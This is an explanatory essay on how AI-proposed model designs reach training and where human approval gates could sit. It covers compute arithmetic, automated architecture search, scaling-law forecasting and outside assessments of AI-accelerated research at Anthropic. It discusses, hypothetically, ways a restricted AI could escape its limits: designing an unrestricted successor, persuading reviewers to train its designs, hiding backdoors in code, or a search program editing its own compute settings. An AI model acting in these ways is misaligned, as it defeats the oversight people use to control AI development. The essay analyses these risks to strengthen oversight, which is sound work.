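# Human and Institutional Gates Between AI-Proposed Designs and Their Training

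## How a restricted AI could produce an unrestricted successor

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots come from training, a process in which computers adjust billions of numbers step by step until a program does some task well. Until recently, people did all the work before training. Researchers chose a design, engineers coded it, and a company paid for the machines. AI systems now do some of this work, and a capable one can propose the design for its successor.

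The risk that an AI will design an unrestricted model matters most for proposals that try to make an AI safe by limiting what it knows or what it may output. Such a *restricted system* might know physics and mathematics but nothing about people. Machine learning, the study of how to build these systems, is also a technical subject, and a system that knows it could describe a *successor*, a new model with none of its own restrictions. This description is a *proposed design*, which specifies the new model's architecture (the arrangement of computations inside it), training method, data, reward or code. Someone still has to turn the design into a trained model, and people and institutions can set *gates* along the way, points at which a design goes no further unless a named person or body permits it.

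The numbers that training adjusts are the model's *parameters*. The data are split into *tokens*, short pieces that are usually words or parts of words, though a token can also be a letter of genetic code. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on chosen examples and on rewards for good answers or finished tasks. This turns the text predictor into an assistant, or an agent that acts on its own.

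### Two proposals for restricted systems

STEM AI is the plainest example of a restricted system. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which read what a network computes internally, to check that it was not thinking about anything else. The training would leave people out because a model needs some idea of how people think to deceive them. Hubinger thought that the best STEM AIs, in the limit of training, would likely have goals that put them at odds with humans, but he hoped the restriction would keep such goals from forming in practice.

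Hubinger also pointed out that a model that considers only things inside its sandbox could create other models that consider things outside it. He raised this as a problem within training, where a learned network may itself come to run a further learning process, and he called extending safety guarantees to that second learner a particularly pernicious problem for STEM AI. His two tentative remedies, preventing all such inner optimization or confining it to the immediate task, apply within training and don't cover a design that the model outputs as text and engineers train on other computers. Such a design could also produce a model that considers things outside the sandbox, but only if someone decides to build it.

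Hubinger also worried that a STEM AI could speed up technology, including the technology for building advanced AI, without improving the understanding of how to make AI safe. Its safety comes from not thinking about humans, so it cannot help align AI systems to them. A STEM AI that is good at designing neural networks would be a nearly pure example of this problem.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent must have intelligence, goals and affordances (the range of actions open to it) to be dangerous. Its proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can take almost no actions. The system's world model generates theories that explain a body of observations. Its inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, returns the probability of Y given X, and keeps no memory between questions.

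Such a system may know a great deal about people, so it is restricted only in a loose sense, by the form of its outputs. But Bengio and colleagues also describe narrow versions, distilled from the general one, which would know only the relevant fields of science and so be restricted in the full sense. A machine that outputs probabilities could easily propose a design. An engineer can list a thousand candidate architectures and ask how probable it is that each one beats the current best on the same budget. Bengio and colleagues also want to train a generator that suggests informative experiments for people to run, which could include comparisons of two architectures.

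Helping to design future AI is one of the three uses Bengio and colleagues intend for the Scientist AI. They argue that an untrusted agent designing superintelligence might propose code with hidden back doors, whereas a system without goals would have no motive to. This is a good argument for trusting the designer's honesty, but it does not settle what the design becomes once someone has trained it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers with other software and feeding back the results. They call for legal and regulatory measures as well as technical ones to guard against this.

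### Why the restriction is not inherited

STEM AI is restricted by its training data and what its parameters encode from those data, and the Scientist AI by its training objective and the format of its answers. A proposed design contains none of these restrictions. Whoever trains the model chooses its data and objective.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had worked out much of the reasoning earlier, for a different purpose. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, imagined one AI rewriting another to a given standard, and wrote the operation as

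Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric) → new AI.

The second system could be optimized to be smarter or, as Drexler suggested, smaller. His scheme reduces it to the most compact program that can still learn, as measured by minimum description length (MDL). That program starts with no knowledge and is taught only what a task requires. The scheme works because the ability to learn is separable from the knowledge learned. Infants, for example, can acquire any language but start with no vocabulary. Drexler pointed out that machine learning already has this separation, since a network can have a very short abstract specification and still absorb gigabytes of data.

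Drexler also considered which knowledge a stripped-down learner would have to keep, and concluded that it presumably falls within the formal sciences, which he listed as mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science. Designing learning systems requires these same subjects, and a science-only curriculum would be least likely to leave them out. He offered the separation as a means of control, since whoever teaches the empty learner decides what it will know. But that gives the same control to anyone who obtains the learner, including someone who wants it to know everything.

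Here is how it could go in practice. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model on mathematics, physics, chemistry, genetics and computer science, and has filtered out every text about human beings. A biologist there works with DNA sequences a million letters long. Her present network compares each position in a sequence with every other, so a sequence ten times as long costs about a hundred times as much to process. She asks the system for a more efficient sequence model. It returns a new kind of layer whose cost grows only in proportion to length, a few pages of code, some recommended settings, and the usual training objective, which is to minimize

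L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here θ is the parameters and xₜ is the token at position t. Training lowers L by raising the probability the model gives to each actual next token.

All of this lies within the system's permitted subjects, and a filter that blocks statements about people would not block any of it. But the formula does not specify what kind of data x is. The biologist trains a model on a folder of genomes. A colleague can swap the tokenizer and use the same code, with enough computing power, to train a model on a copy of the public internet, including arguments, court records, love letters and sales scripts. Post-training with rewards for finished tasks can then make that model an agent. The restricted system can therefore design the model without knowing anything about those subjects or about agents.

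The successor is not completely independent of its designer's limits. A designer that has seen only genomes may produce an architecture that suits genomes but does poorly on English, and it has no way to check. This makes a good unrestricted successor less likely on the first attempt, but it does not restrict the successor that results. The successor would also inherit some of the designer's ignorance if engineers built it from the designer's parameters or trained it only on the designer's outputs. But whoever trains the successor decides whether to do either, and more pretraining on other data can undo the effects.

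A stricter remedy is to remove machine learning from the list of permitted subjects. This would help with requests that are openly about machine learning, but it is harder to enforce against a question about fitting a function of ten billion variables to noisy measurements. Machine learning consists largely of linear algebra, calculus, probability and programming, and a science model needs all of these. Drexler cautioned that in some areas the inferences a system can draw from one domain to another may be broad and unpredictable.

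### A design is inert until someone trains it

The case for gates rests on the claim that a proposed design does nothing by itself. It has no trained parameters, so it cannot answer a question, write a program or deceive anyone until someone uses computing power to train it.

How much computing power? Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and for the usual kind of network they estimate the total with

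C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts the ones in use.)

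Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 475 years, and ten thousand such chips would need about seventeen days. Writing the design takes far less compute. If the designing system is the same size and its answer runs to 20,000 tokens, it needs 2 operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is about ten seconds on one chip. Training therefore takes 1.5 billion times as much compute as the proposal. Even if the system deliberates for a thousand times as many tokens, the ratio is still over a million. An AI can therefore produce a great many proposals with little compute, but turning one of them into a large model is still a slow and expensive project that some organization has to undertake.

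The claim assumes that the designing system cannot start a training run itself, and it does not apply to automated search methods that train candidate designs as part of the search. Refusing to train a design also does not destroy it. The text could be kept or leaked, and someone else with the computers and the desire to train it could do so later.

A text that cannot act on its own can still have effects through the people who read it, as Bengio and colleagues note of question-answering systems in general. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) showed that much depends on how developers score the advice. Let p be the probability that people train a proposed design, V the value of the outcome if they do, and V₀ the value if they don't. A system optimized for results is in effect optimized for pV + (1 − p)V₀. Whenever V is larger than V₀, it can improve its score by persuading people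 to train the design, which raises p. A system scored on V alone gains nothing from persuasion, because V already assumes that people accept the proposal. A developer who wants people to make a real decision about training therefore has a reason to reward only V.

A STEM AI's successor would not inherit its ignorance of people, but the restriction still offers some protection when the STEM AI hands over a design, because it leaves the AI poorly equipped to manipulate the person who reads the design.

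### Keeping the decision with people

In a 2019 book-length report, Drexler argued that AI could undergo very fast recursive improvement without any agent that modifies itself. He was largely arguing against older accounts of runaway AI progress, which tended to picture a single agent rewriting its own code, faster and faster, with no step at which anyone could intervene. In his account, AI improves through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing architectures, training components, testing them, and deciding where resources go. AI systems can take over these tasks one by one, and better AI tools then help to make still better ones. People set up the process that improves this body of technology, and they can keep a role in it.

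In his chapter on human oversight, Drexler asks whether oversight must slow research, and distinguishes three forms of it. *Participation* means people acting inside the research loop, which may cause delay. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching such things as information flows, resource allocation and the capabilities of finished components, so that people can intervene for safety. According to Drexler, guidance and monitoring need not slow research because both can happen outside the loop.

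This supports gates less than it may seem to. A rule that each design needs someone's permission before training is participation in Drexler's sense, which he considers optional. Elsewhere in the same report, he wrote that the safety requirements for human oversight of basic AI research are minimal, because basic research (algorithms, architectures, training methods) need not affect the world directly. Risk enters mostly with applications, which he expected to involve people extensively.

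That line is hard to hold for general-purpose models. To find out whether an architecture works at full size, developers have to train a full-size model, which can then already do a great many things. The research result is therefore also the potential application. If that is right, a human should decide whether to proceed just before a large training run, even on Drexler's own reasoning about where the risk lies. A two-day review before the seventeen-day run worked out above would add only about 12 percent to the total time, though a two-day review of every small experiment would slow research much more.

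Drexler expected people to keep making the larger decisions. He argued that machines will take over choices where speed decides the outcome, such as missile defense. In strategic planning, in his view, quality matters more than speed, and a system that could make an excellent decision could just as well offer a person excellent options to choose from.

In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) demanded that people keep this decision. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI should be able to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and it explicitly includes creating new AI systems of similar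 or greater abilities. Because the rule concerns what a system is *able* to do, a developer cannot meet it with a system that has these abilities but refrains from using them.

A restricted system that only writes designs does not cross this line, because it cannot train anything. A laboratory that trains one of its designs does not cross it either, as long as people there approve the run and carry it out. The wording does not specify who must approve or what they must know about the design, so an engineer who launches a training run on code that nobody has read has arguably supplied both the approval and the assistance. In its passages on enforcement, IDAIS also called for governments to require registration of training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and for developers to bear the burden of showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

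## The steps from a proposed design to a trained model

A rule that people must approve training does not specify which training run they must approve. Researchers usually train many small versions of a new design, then a few larger ones, and only then commit thousands of chips to a full-size model. To illustrate these steps, suppose a laboratory gets the biologist's long-sequence layer from its restricted system and wants to know whether the layer belongs in a large language model.

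### From a page of text to a short list

An AI system can propose a design with seconds of computing, and anyone with access to the system can ask for one. A reviewer who read every answer before it left the system could stop a particular design, but an engineer can ask again in different words.

Next, someone turns the text into a runnable program. This might take an engineer a day or a coding agent a few minutes, unless the restricted system has already written the code. At software companies, a second engineer usually reads new code before it joins the shared codebase, which acts as a partial gate. But that engineer is looking for bugs, and a researcher who only wants to try an idea can run a private copy that nobody else has read.

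The program then goes into *proxy runs*, small, inexpensive training runs that estimate how a design would perform at full size. Each run needs the code, some data and one or two chips, and mainly produces a single number, the loss on text that the model did not see in training. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* described this process of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs as much of the daily work of AI research in 2025. Researchers normally launch such runs within a compute allowance and don't ask permission for each. A gate here would stop a design very early, but someone would have to answer thousands of requests, and each refusal would hold back a model too small to do much.

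A researcher or a small team usually selects a short list of designs by comparing their losses, which takes almost no resources. The best score on a long list is partly luck. If none of a thousand candidates improves on the existing design, and random variation between runs spreads their scores in a bell curve, the top candidate will still score about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average. Only further runs will show that its lead was due to chance.

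Stopping one design at selection achieves little, because the next on the list takes its place. Who makes the selection matters more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If an AI ranks a thousand designs and sends only the top five forward, the people at every later gate can choose only among those five. A laboratory can keep this choice by having people draw up the shortlist or by using a fixed rule, such as lowest loss.

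### Climbing to full size

Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so the laboratory trains its shortlisted designs at several sizes. The table shows a possible sequence, which ends with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. It uses C ≈ 6ND, the same chip as before (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) and an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one chip | Chip rental |
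|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy run | 20 million | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 minutes | $0.17 |
| Small test | 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13 hours | $27 |
| Large test | 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 170 days | $8,200 |
| Full-scale run | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 475 years | $8.3 million |

Real runs cost more than this because small models use chips inefficiently and experiments fail. The largest published estimate for a full-scale run is also well above the bottom row. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about four billion times as much as the proxy run.

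Researchers plot the loss at each size and fit a curve to it, typically of the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Here E is the error that no amount of training removes, A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Suppose the new layer has the same E as the old design and cuts the rest of the loss by 5 percent at proxy size, but has an α of 0.047 where the old design has 0.050. That difference is too slight to detect in a few small runs. The two curves cross at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after compute has grown by a factor of (1/0.95)^(1/0.003), or about 27 million. At the scale of the full run in the table, the old design has the lower loss.

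The larger tests are meant to catch such cases. Each one needs a request for chips, so the people who allocate a laboratory's computing power already decide which designs go further. A safety gate could use the same requests. At this point there might be five designs to consider instead of a thousand, and even the large test uses only about a thousandth of the computing power of the full-scale run.

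The *full-scale run* trains one design on trillions of tokens, using thousands of chips for weeks or months, and produces a *base model*, which has not yet had any post-training. The run uses so much of a company's computing power that the leadership normally decides whether and when to start it. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the delay, or to a November start.

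A gate here would hold back the large new model itself, unlike a gate at any earlier step. It can also be applied more than once, because engineers save copies of the parameters at intervals and can stop a run, test the latest copy and continue later. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring large runs involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions, so the design that finishes training may differ somewhat from the one that somebody approved.

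### After pretraining

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Specialist teams usually run it, often in many versions at once. A gate here could keep a base model from becoming an agent, which matters for the restricted designer's case because neither STEM AI nor the Scientist AI is supposed to act in the world. But the base model already exists by then, and anyone who obtains a copy can post-train it, so this gate also depends on how well the company guards the parameters.

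The company next starts using the model internally, often well before any public release. The input is a trained model and the output is work, which may include proposals for the next model. This requires only the computing needed to run the model, and the company decides alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were already in use by staff. A gate at this step cannot undo the training, but it can keep a new model from immediately designing its own successor. The 14-day waiting period that Amodei announced along with the pretraining delay applies here.

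### Systems that train while they search

Some design systems make "before training" a hard point to find, because they train candidates in order to design. The method has a long history. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, then at Google, published the best-known early version in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their *controller*, a small neural network, wrote out the description of another network as a series of choices, such as how many filters a layer has and which earlier layers feed into it. A program built that network, trained it on small photographs and measured its accuracy on photographs it had not seen. The accuracy then served as the controller's reward. Zoph and Le adjusted the controller's parameters θ in the direction

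(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b),

where m is the number of networks in a batch, aₜ is the choice at step t in describing network k, Rₖ is the reward that network k earned, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Choices that led to better-than-average networks became more likely, and the loop started again.

The search trained 12,800 networks on the photographs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. The best network had an error rate of 3.65 percent, close to that of the best human designs at the time. A rule requiring permission before training would have required either 12,800 permissions or one for the whole search, granted before anyone knew what it would find.

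A year later, in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Le and two colleagues used the same small photographs to search only for a small block of layers. In a separate step, they stacked many copies of the best block and trained the resulting network on a much larger collection of photographs. The search was automatic, but people decided to build the large version.

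*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that uses language models to search for linear attention architectures, which are much the same as what the biologist asked for. One AI module reads the results so far and a library of published research, then proposes and codes a new architecture. Another trains it and fixes the code when it fails, and a third analyzes the outcome for the next round. Each design's score combines training loss, benchmark results and a language model's assessment of the design.

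Liu and colleagues report 1,773 experiments using 20,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) and 106 architectures that they call state of the art. The exploratory models had about 20 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens each, as in the proxy run above. Liu and colleagues then scaled the promising ones up to 340 million parameters. If all 1,773 experiments had been the smaller size, together they would have needed about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

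The title compares this result with the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, which is a large claim for models of this size. "State of the art" here means better than a few comparison designs at 340 million parameters, and the crossing curves above show how such a lead can disappear. With 1,773 attempts, some of the apparent winners in the first round will have been lucky, though retesting them at a larger size partly corrects for this. Liu and colleagues also present a "scaling law" for discovery, in which the number of successful architectures rises steadily with the amount of computing used, but a search whose success rate never improved would produce the same line. The experiment does show that a system can run the early steps, from proposal to short list, without a person in between.

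By March 2026 this no longer required a research group. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published *autoresearch*, a small program in which a coding agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip, keeps the change if the loss on unseen text falls, and repeats. He expected it to run about a hundred experiments overnight. At the speed assumed in the table, a five-minute run uses 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the same as one of ASI-ARCH's exploratory runs. The loop also works for safety research. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) cites work at Anthropic in which thousands of agents proposed and tested ideas in parallel, and he estimates that such groups could soon write far more than any staff of reviewers could read.

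AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches in a similar way but doesn't have to train anything. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Google's general-purpose language models, called Gemini, then suggest edits. The system runs and scores each new version and stores the best in a database, which supplies examples for the next round. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues (2025) report that the system made a basic matrix-multiplication routine used in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened that training by 1 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

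Google measured both effects on its own systems, so outsiders can't check them. The method also works only where a program can score the answer, which suits the speed of a routine much better than the safety of a model. The 1 percent effect is modest, but it reached a full-scale run without anyone proposing a new model, so a reviewer who looked only at the architecture would have found nothing new.

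If a laboratory connects its restricted system to a loop like ASI-ARCH, the loop automatically trains small versions of the system's designs. A gate "before training" then comes too late for these proxy runs and in practice controls only the increase in scale. The laboratory can still set the gate in advance as two compute limits, one for each run and one for the whole search. For the biologist's layer, these might be 2 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough for everything ASI-ARCH did at its smallest size. The system that allocates chips has to enforce the limits, because the search program may be able to edit its own settings. Governments can also set such limits, as compute thresholds.

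### Designs that need no large run

A new architecture usually needs a full-scale training run, because the old model's parameters don't fit the new arrangement of computations. Many other designs start from an existing model. Some involve *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further on new examples, or changing the rewards in post-training. Others leave the parameters unchanged and add software that gives the model a memory, tools, or many copies of itself to delegate to.

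By the same formula, fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of its pretraining compute. Training it by reward takes more compute per token because the model must also write the answers that earn the reward, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/750 of the pretraining compute. Software around the model requires no training.

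Such changes can matter as much as a new architecture. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its existing base model by posing problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek later put all the extra training behind the released R1 at about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for the base model.

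Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, whose abilities come largely from this sort of training. When OpenAI published a graph of its models' pretraining losses in 2026, the commentator thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining loss captures only part of what makes a model useful, and he mentions a concern that the graph's shape is partly due to how OpenAI measured the loss. But if he is even roughly right, a gate on new pretraining runs would have missed most of the gains in OpenAI's models in those years.

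This is the easiest way for a restricted system to contribute to an unrestricted successor. An engineer might ask the restricted system how to divide the credit for a single final score among five hundred decisions. This is a legitimate statistical question, and a good answer is also a method for training agents. The engineer could apply it to a model whose parameters are already public and which was trained on a large amount of text about people. This would not involve a full-scale training run, so a gate on large runs would not apply.

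Some training after pretraining is large, however. When xAI launched Grok 4, it said it had used about as much computing on training by reward as on pretraining. A rule that counts both stages together would cover such a run. A gate at first internal use would also cover changes that need less computing, including changes to the software around the model, if the company treats each substantial change as a new system. It would not apply to someone outside the company who makes the change using public parameters.

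### How much design work AI does now

The available measurements come from companies whose general-purpose models have no subject restrictions. They show how much of the work of turning a proposed design into a trained model has already moved to AI, and where people still take part.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of AI's share in its research and development, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. By its count, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, where "led" means that Claude carried the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Because the index covers all kinds of research, it does not show how much of a new model's architecture or training recipe came from Claude.

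According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a footnote to a post that the company's latest models have had meaningful design input from AI, but he did not quantify it. In the same footnote, he attributed the steep improvement in OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the design contribution in similar terms. Neither account specifies what the AI contributed, which could be anything from a better data mix to a new kind of layer.

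The most detailed outside look is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

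METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that number very uncertain. The figure is a share of the speedup, not of all the work. If the pace has doubled, the acceleration is half of the present pace, and 80 percent of that half is 40 percent. Taken at face value, the estimate then implies that Anthropic would still be making about 60 percent of its current progress without AI's contribution. The 40 percent is not a share of design either, since AI can speed up research by fixing code or monitoring runs as well as by suggesting architectures.

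The benchmark result also depends on the calculation method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR thought it might be underestimating the effect if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

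Staff estimates are much higher but much less reliable. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, estimated that the latest internal model let them work at up to 12 times their normal speed. METR considered this very weak evidence. An earlier METR review (2026) objected to a staff survey in Anthropic's risk reporting, partly because of its sample size and wording. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, based his estimate on code output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. He gave this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

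METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, although it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. People at Anthropic were therefore still taking part in those stages in October 2026, and a company could in principle ask them to stop.

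The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that showing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but withholding them leaves outsiders dependent on METR's judgment. Outsiders also have reason not to rely on Anthropic's own account, because METR compared the public version of the company's August risk report with private data and found that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating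 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Speed is only indirect evidence of who designs the models. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and do little to test generating research ideas or choosing between them. They recommend that companies also record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and what AI systems have permission to do. Companies could share the more sensitive records with auditors or governments only. A list of permissions would reveal no trade secrets about architecture, but it would show whether an AI system can start a training run without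 anyone's approval, and how large that run can be.

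## What a reviewer can tell about a design before it is trained

Suppose a laboratory does require a person to approve each full-scale run, and the biologist's long-sequence layer has reached that step. The reviewer has a few pages of code, the restricted system's description of what the code does, and the results of some small runs. She has to judge whether the design works as described, how capable the trained model will be, and how it will behave. She can check most of the description in a day or two and estimate capability within limits, but she can learn little about behavior until the model is trained.

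### Whether the design works as described

According to the description, the layer's running time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The reviewer can test this in minutes, without training anything, by timing the layer on 10,000 tokens and on 100,000. The longer sequence should take about ten times as long. If it takes a hundred times as long, the layer is still comparing every position with every other.

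Reading the code can turn up mistakes that timing misses. If an indexing error gives the layer access to the token it is supposed to predict, the model can copy the answer, and its loss drops sharply. An automated search that ranks designs by loss would put this one at the top. The reviewer can check for the error by changing one token, which should not change the model's prediction for that position.

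She can also remove the design's parts one at a time, which is called *ablation*. Suppose the layer has eight parts, and the restricted system attributes the improvement to a new memory component. Nine proxy runs, one with the whole layer and one without each part, cost about $1.50 at the rental price assumed earlier. She would repeat each run a few times, because random variation can look like an effect. If the loss is the same without the memory component, the explanation is wrong, even if the layer works. Two parts can both look useless when she removes one at a time if each compensates when the other is missing, but she can test all 28 pairs for another $5.

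Small-scale ablations can mislead because a part that does nothing in a small model may matter a great deal in a large one. Repeating the eight removals at full size would cost about $66 million. The checks are meant to catch honest mistakes, so a reviewer should trust them less if the designer might be hiding something.

### How capable the model will be

Researchers call the curve that they fit to the results of small runs a *scaling law*. The earlier formula used compute alone. The more common form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use in *Small-Scale Experiments*, separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

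L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

E is again the error that no amount of training removes. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. Suppose the laboratory fits this curve to its small runs and gets E = 1.7, A = B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For the proxy run, with 20 million parameters and 1 billion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.7 + 1.32 + 1.21 = 4.23,

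and for the full-scale run, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens,

L = 1.7 + 0.07 + 0.09 = 1.86.

At a loss of 4.23, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 70 equally likely tokens, compared with six or seven at a loss of 1.86.

E makes up 40 percent of the loss in the proxy run and 91 percent in the full-scale run, so the forecast depends almost entirely on a number that the small runs measure poorly. Lourie and colleagues showed this by fitting the same kind of curve to separate samples of 128 small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out because each sample gave a different estimate of E.

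They also found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to their *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable scaling law. With 256 combinations, a curve fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters correctly predicted the loss of one with 268 million. But that model was only about eight times the size of the largest in the fit. The full-scale model in the example is 14 times the size of the laboratory's own 7-billion-parameter test and 5,000 times the size of its proxy model.

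A reviewer can ask how many settings the laboratory tried for the new layer and how many for the old design. In Lourie and colleagues' smallest models, 7.9 percent of random settings came close to the best achievable loss. At that rate, four random tries have a 28 percent chance of including at least one such setting, and 64 tries have a chance of over 99 percent. A researcher who tries many settings for the new layer and only a few for the old design will probably conclude that the new layer is better, even if it isn't.

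Lourie and colleagues tested their method on an architecture question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. A transformer, the usual design for language models, contains normalization layers that keep its internal numbers in a workable range, and designers can put them before or after each main block of computation. Across about 1,500 small models, which together took as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, "before" did better at every size they compared. Extrapolating further gave no clear answer, because "after" eventually wins if each design has its own E, but "before" stays ahead if both share one. Lourie and colleagues chose "before", which is today's standard, partly because "after" had been harder to tune throughout. That was a sensible judgment call, and the reviewer of a new layer will often have to make a similar one with less data.

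### From loss to abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a reviewer would not know which abilities the model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a small part of that text. Suppose one token in a million depends on being able to find a certain kind of software flaw, and the probability the model gives those tokens rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000,000, or 0.0000045, which no forecast is accurate enough to show.

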